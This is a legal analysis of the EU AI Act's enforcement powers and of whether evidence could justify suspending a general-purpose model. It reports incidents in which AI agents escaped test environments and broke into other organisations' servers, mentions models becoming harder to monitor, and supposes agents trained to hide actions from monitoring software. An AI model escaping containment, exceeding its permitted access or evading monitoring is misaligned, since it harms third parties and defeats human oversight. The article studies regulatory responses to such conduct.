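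The threat of a fine makes the request more than advice, but it is unclear whether the provider can challenge the request before being fined. EU courts review acts with binding legal effects, and a provider could argue that a request backed by a fine has such effects. The Commission might reply that the provider should wait and challenge the fine. Unlike Article 93, the Omnibus rules for AI systems distinguish simple requests for information, which companies may decline, from decisions, which they must obey and can challenge at once.

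The Article sets no time limit on a restriction and no date for reviewing it. To avoid a restriction, a provider of a model with systemic risk may propose its own mitigation measures in a structured dialogue, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

### Interim measures under the 2026 rules

Article 5(3) of the July 2026 Regulation adds a power for the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. There must also be a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act.

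Scientific uncertainty alone would not meet the second condition. But Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, so if a provider has not examined a serious risk, evidence of the danger may also be evidence of a breach. This is less likely if the provider has done everything the Act requires and experts are still worried about its model.

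The power itself may be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the Regulation under two provisions of the Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither provision mentions interim bans. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), an implementing measure may carry out legislation but not add to it. A provider could argue that the Commission has turned its power to request measures into a power to order them. The Commission could answer that the Act already allows it to seek a model's withdrawal, and that the Regulation only sets out how to handle urgent cases. The provider's argument looks stronger, because the Regulation's own preamble refers only to requesting measures before proceedings open.

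These rules cover only models and entered into force on 10 August 2026. Separate rules for the AI Office's proceedings on AI systems were still in draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

| Power | Who acts | Evidence required | Possible result | Review or time limit |
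|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 79 | National authority | Sufficient reason to evaluate; a breach to restrict | Correction, recall or provisional ban | Three months for objections, then EU review |
| Article 82 | National authority | Finding that a compliant high-risk system presents a risk | Measures to remove the risk | Commission decision, no deadline |
| Articles 75a to 75c | AI Office | Reasonable grounds to investigate; a breach for a non-compliance decision | Binding corrective measures and fines | Court of Justice |
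| Article 93, mitigation | Commission | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | Request, backed by fines | No time limit |
| Article 93, withdrawal | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Request, backed by fines | No time limit |
| Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Interim order, including a ban | No time limit |

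### National bans and other EU laws

A member state has little room to ban an AI system outside these procedures. The Act's first recital rules out national restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them. Under Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, states may still, for example, protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, and they keep their powers over national security. The Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, so a national law on training models might fall outside the harmonised field. The stricter review in the Norwegian and Danish food cases would then be the nearest guide. However, the recital's reference to development suggests that such a law would fall within the harmonised field.

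Article 114 TFEU, on which the Act partly rests, gives member states another, narrow way to depart from common EU rules. Under paragraph 4, a state may keep an existing law to protect major public interests such as health or public security. Under paragraph 5, it may introduce a new law only if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state arose after the EU adopted its rules. A government seeking a new law because of AI-assisted cyberattacks or harm to consumers would usually meet neither condition. In 2007, the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's refusal to let Upper Austria ban genetically modified organisms, because the region had not shown a problem specific to it.

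The state must notify its law to the Commission, which normally has six months to approve or reject it. If the Commission does not decide in time, the law is deemed approved. Paragraph 8 lets a state with a specific public health problem ask the Commission to consider proposing EU measures, but does not allow the state to act alone. Paragraph 10 provides for safeguard clauses in EU legislation, and the procedures in Articles 79 to 82 serve that purpose for AI.

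The General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988) covers consumer products where more specific EU safety rules do not. Unlike the AI Act, it expressly requires authorities to take due account of the precautionary principle. They can withdraw or recall a dangerous product. The factors for judging safety include a product's ability to learn and change, so a talking toy could be dangerous under this Regulation even if its AI is not high-risk under the AI Act. It is less clear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product, and the Regulation protects health and safety, not fundamental rights in general.

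So far, urgent action against AI services has come through data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. It cited inadequate information for users, the apparent lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, inaccurate output about people and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. On 30 January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them, and it found their answers wholly inadequate.

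Both orders were based on suspected breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation, which allows an authority to limit or ban the processing of personal data. Neither depended on scientific uncertainty about what the models could do, so they are precedents for acting quickly against an AI service but not for applying the 2003 judgment to one. When another country's authority is the lead supervisor of a company, a national authority can still adopt urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months.

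### Where the precautionary principle appears

The AI Act does not appear to name the precautionary principle in any article or recital. The Omnibus uses the word "precautionary", but only in a provision that lets the AI Office seek a judge's authorisation in advance for an inspection.

The AI Act's failure to mention the precautionary principle would not stop a court from applying it. The 1997 food Regulation did not mention it either, and the Court still interpreted the safeguard clause Italy had used in light of the principle. A recital naming the principle would have helped courts interpret the Act but could not have overridden the conditions in its articles. An article, like the one in the General Product Safety Regulation, would have bound the authorities, although they would still have needed evidence. The case law concerns health, safety and the environment, and courts have yet to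 decide whether precaution can justify action against an uncertain risk to fundamental rights, which many AI cases would involve.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to the precautionary principle in its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers only models with systemic risk. In the chapter's opening principles, signatories recognise that precaution has a role where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and that they should consider where research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. They also accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out systemic risk. In that respect, signatories need more certainty that a model is safe than the Court requires an authority to have that a product is dangerous.

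The Code is voluntary, according to a statement by the chapter's drafters that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The European Commission accepts that providers can rely on the chapter to comply with their duties, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The original Act allowed the Commission to give a code general validity across the EU, but the Omnibus removed that power. The chapter's reference to precaution can therefore inform what the Commission expects of a company that has signed the Code, but it does not bind other companies or lower the threshold for the Commission's own measures under Article 93.

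## Whether evidence about AI would meet the standard

The Commission had a real case to consider almost as soon as its powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. (Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or using websites.) OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and a version of Anthropic's model Claude attacked three organisations.

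### What the Commission has done so far

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. It also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their duties to assess and reduce risks, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

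On the same day, researchers published details of how OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, in May. A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the AI Act required about the RubyGems attack.

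OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report of 14 October. The Commission then asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

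By 6 December 2026 the Commission had issued no orders against OpenAI or Anthropic. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### A hypothetical suspension

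No decision yet shows what evidence the Commission would rely on, so an invented example has to serve. Suppose the Commission wants a provider to take a general-purpose model with systemic risk off the EU market for three months. It might have any of three files:

- File A contains only general arguments that advanced AI may escape human control.
- File B contains a report of an incident and an evaluation that reproduces the behaviour in the model on sale. Nobody knows how likely the behaviour is to cause harm.
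- File C contains incidents involving a research model that the provider has not released.

The 2003 judgment required specific evidence, an assessment using the best evidence available, and a necessary measure. It also relied on the measure being temporary, and the three-month limit meets this condition in every file. Because the Commission, not a member state, is acting here, a court might prefer the wording of *Alpharma* or *Bayer CropScience*, but those judgments also exclude hypothetical risks.

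| Condition | File A | File B | File C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific evidence | No | Yes | Only about the research model |
| Best available evidence | No, because nobody has tested the model | Yes, if the tests are sound | Not until someone tests the model on sale |
| Necessary | Impossible to judge | Only if narrower limits would fail | Doubtful |
| AI Act conditions for acting on a systemic risk | Not met | Probably met | Disputed |

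### General arguments about advanced AI

File A might include the kind of material cited in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025). The paper cites public warnings from scientists and political leaders, and a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century.

These are serious opinions, but none concerns the model in the example, and they would support suspending every other advanced model equally well. The Court ruled out reasons "of a general nature" in 2003. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks that the AI Act covers, but this does not show that a particular model poses that risk.

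File A would also fail because the Commission could have tested the model but has not, so its assessment is not as complete as possible. The file also lacks the evaluation required for a request for mitigation, and without that evaluation the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary.

General research is more useful when it identifies a mechanism. Suppose experiments on other models showed that a training method teaches agents to hide their actions from monitoring software, and the provider had used that method. The Commission could then reason as it did in *Bayer CropScience*, where it extended findings about treated seeds to leaf sprays, a use nobody had assessed. It would have to explain why the method should have the same effect on the provider's model, and a quick test of that model would still be better evidence.

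### An incident reproduced in the model on sale

Suppose the provider in File B reports that its model, working as an agent, left a test environment and logged in to another company's server. The AI Office's evaluators then give the version on sale 200 similar tasks, and it does the same in six.

This is specific evidence, but its strength depends on how the evaluators ran the test. If they removed safeguards that every customer's version has, the six cases may be weak evidence about the product. A provider could also complain, as in the titanium dioxide case, that the evaluators left out relevant evidence, such as the provider's own test results.

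The six cases give a 3% rate for a behaviour in a test, but not the probability of harm in ordinary use, which depends on what customers ask the model to do and how well other companies protect their servers. The AI Act defines risk by both probability and severity, so the provider could argue that the Commission has established severity but not probability. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its recent guidelines set out a method for calculating risk. It proposes starting with severity when classifying AI systems.

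In *Bayer CropScience* the Commission could act without knowing how many bees a colony could lose, and *Alpharma* allows it to act on a fairly low probability of harm if that harm would be grave and permanent. The Commission would still need some reason to think that harm could follow, and an actual break-in is one. File B would therefore probably satisfy the evidence test in paragraph 113.

The necessity of a full suspension is harder to show. If the model misbehaves only when it has internet access, the Commission could ask the provider to cut that access and leave the rest of the service running. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify whether they could require such limits until a company fixes the problem. A full suspension would be easier to defend if the provider could not show that the narrower limit worked.

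File B would probably also give the Commission the "serious and substantiated concern" it needs to request mitigation. The Commission would have to explain why the risk is systemic, since one break-in at a small firm might not have significant effects across the EU. It should be able to do this for a model that many people use as an agent and that can enter servers without permission. For an immediate interim order, the Commission would also need an apparent breach of the Act, such as a failure to assess this risk or report the incident.

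Pandit points out that a provider can reply that it has replaced the model. The Commission would then have specific evidence about a product no longer on sale. If the replacement is a lightly modified version of the old model, the Commission could reasonably assume that the behaviour persists, at least until new tests are ready. If the provider trained the replacement separately, the Commission would need to repeat the evaluation.

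### An incident in a model that nobody can buy

The provider in File C has not put its research model on the market, so there is nothing to suspend. The Commission could try to suspend the provider's existing product instead, but it would need a reason to think that the product behaves the same way, such as the two models sharing much of their training. Since the Commission can test the product, a court would expect it to do so. If the test reproduced the behaviour, the Commission would have the kind of evidence described in File B.

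The AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release is a further obstacle. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

The Commission takes a broader view of its powers. It told Soares's outlet, Tech Policy Press, that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. This is compatible with the exemption if the provider later releases the model, because its duties could then extend back to the model's development, but it is harder to reconcile with the exemption if the provider never releases it.

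Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews interview in which an unnamed Commission official made a narrower argument. The official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer has put into service.

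Scannell's reading is closer to the text. The exemption depends on whether the provider has put the model on the market, and a break-in does not put it there, however much damage it causes. The Commission's position is stronger if it uses the incident to question how the provider manages the risks of models already on the market. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources said the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

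Even if the Commission won that argument, a market suspension might not help, because the provider could keep running the research model in its own laboratory, where the escape happened. A suspension that left the danger in place would not count as necessary to prevent it. An order to improve containment would address the danger more directly, although the exemption could block that too.

The real incidents could belong in File B or File C, depending on whether the models on sale behave the same way. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the EU already has some means of building a File B.

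### When the provider does not supply the information

The Commission could complain that it has not received enough information from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Italy complained about the maize companies. That was a weak basis for Italy's ban and would be a weak one for suspending a model. If missing information counted as evidence of a specific risk, an authority could create grounds for a ban by asking more questions than a company could answer.

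The AI Act gives the Commission other ways to respond. As Cornelißen explains, the Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to a model. It can also carry out its own evaluation. A court would therefore ask whether the Commission had used these powers before imposing a suspension.

A provider's refusal to supply data matters more when the Commission already has specific evidence. In File B, the provider might hold logs showing how often its agents had entered other companies' systems, but refuse to hand them over. The 2003 judgment does not directly address this case. Paragraph 112 excuses an incomplete assessment when the scientific data are inadequate, but here the data exist and the provider is withholding them. The better view is that an authority that has tried every reasonable way to get the data has made its assessment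 "as complete as possible" in the circumstances, because otherwise a company could prevent a restriction by withholding the evidence for it.

Failure to report an incident could also help the Commission show an apparent breach of the Act, which it needs for an interim order. It would still have to show an urgent risk of serious damage. OpenAI's missing RubyGems report, for example, may be a breach, but the Commission would have to establish the risk from what the agents did.

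Some of the Commission's public statements suggest a heavier burden on companies. On 14 September Regnier said that companies have to prove their services are safe to operate in the EU, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. That overstates the law on general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks, but they do not need EU approval before launch. In *Bayer CropScience*, once the Commission had raised reasonable doubt, the company had to show that its insecticides met the approval criteria. The AI Act has no such criteria for models, so the Commission has less basis for shifting the burden of proof to companies.

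### Does a possible catastrophe need less evidence?

Druzin and colleagues would go further than the 2003 test allows. They argue that the precautionary principle and the right to life give states a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability, but say it is generally agreed to be more than zero. They cite in support paragraph 111 of the 2003 judgment, under which a state may act before a risk becomes fully apparent.

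Paragraph 111 has to be read with paragraphs 106 and 113, which exclude purely hypothetical risks and require specific evidence. A probability of harm above zero is not enough, because, as the reasoning in *Alpharma* implies, almost any product has one.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Druzin and colleagues discuss whether states must regulate AI, whereas the Court was deciding when a state could ban a particular food. A state could fulfil a duty to regulate by requiring testing and incident reports by law, without having to suspend a model on the basis of File A.

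A harder objection is that evidence may arrive too late. If an authority waits for reports of illness before it bans a food, the harm may be terrible but it is limited. If the first clear evidence that a model can escape control is a catastrophe, a rule that requires specific evidence has failed. Evidence may also go out of date before anyone can use it. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares of the industry's pace: "What happened today, tomorrow is already old".

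The 2003 test allows for part of this, because the Commission does not have to wait for actual harm or for ongoing studies to finish, and it can give great weight to irreversible harm. Smaller incidents can also provide specific evidence before a disaster, as the break-ins of 2026 did, but this depends on companies noticing and reporting them. The AI Act's scientific panel has warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary.

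Whether the evidence would meet the standard also depends on the Commission's capacity to run tests. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A court might accept a less complete assessment in an emergency, but it would be less sympathetic if the Commission had simply not hired enough evaluators.

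Pour Demain and other groups have asked EU leaders to fund more independent checks, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also ask the Commission to be ready to move from information requests to evaluations, market removal and fines. This sequence fits the case law because each step can produce the evidence for the next.

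### Is food the right comparison?

Ljupcho Grozdanovski and Jérôme De Cooman, and separately Martin Ebers, argue that the AI Act itself rests on thin empirical evidence. If they are right, it might seem unfair to require more evidence from an authority that wants to restrict one model than the legislature had when it regulated the whole industry.

EU law treats legislation differently from measures against individual companies. The legislature has wide discretion, as *Blaise* and *Symphony* confirmed, and may decide as a matter of policy that certain uses of AI need stricter rules. An authority applying those rules to one company must meet the conditions they contain. It therefore needs adequate evidence for a suspension even if the legislation was based on thin evidence. In that case the individual assessment is more important, because nobody may have examined the particular risk before.

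Another objection is that EU digital law treats risk as harm to people's rights, not as a matter of scientific uncertainty. On this view, whether an AI system discriminates unlawfully is a legal question that the food cases cannot help answer. Gasiola and colleagues describe a tension within the AI Act, which applies its numerical-sounding definition of risk to rights such as dignity and a fair trial. Some scholars they cite consider it contradictory to measure the value of a fundamental right at all.

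This is a good reason not to apply the 2003 test mechanically to every AI system. If an employer uses software to reject job applicants because of their ethnicity, an authority can object without toxicology or anything like it, but it still needs facts such as how often the software rejects members of each group. Gasiola and colleagues think that the two approaches can be reconciled by using measurement to inform judgments about which harms are acceptable. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose methods that make their systems look less risky. An authority should therefore be cautious about treating a provider's own figures as the best evidence available.

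The objection is much weaker against the suspension in the example. Whether a model will break into servers, and how much damage that could do, are factual questions that experts may be uncertain about. The comparison with food is still imperfect, because providers can update a model overnight, while a batch of flour does not change after sale. The Commission would still need evidence, but updates affect how long that evidence stays useful and how often the Commission should review a restriction.

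On 16 November 2026 two EU advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. Its abstract does not name the precautionary principle and recommends a "proportionate, risk-based approach". It also recommends stronger testing and safeguards where AI is highly autonomous or its deployment would be difficult to reverse. The Commission could cite this advice to explain why it takes such risks seriously, but it would still need evidence about a specific model to suspend it.
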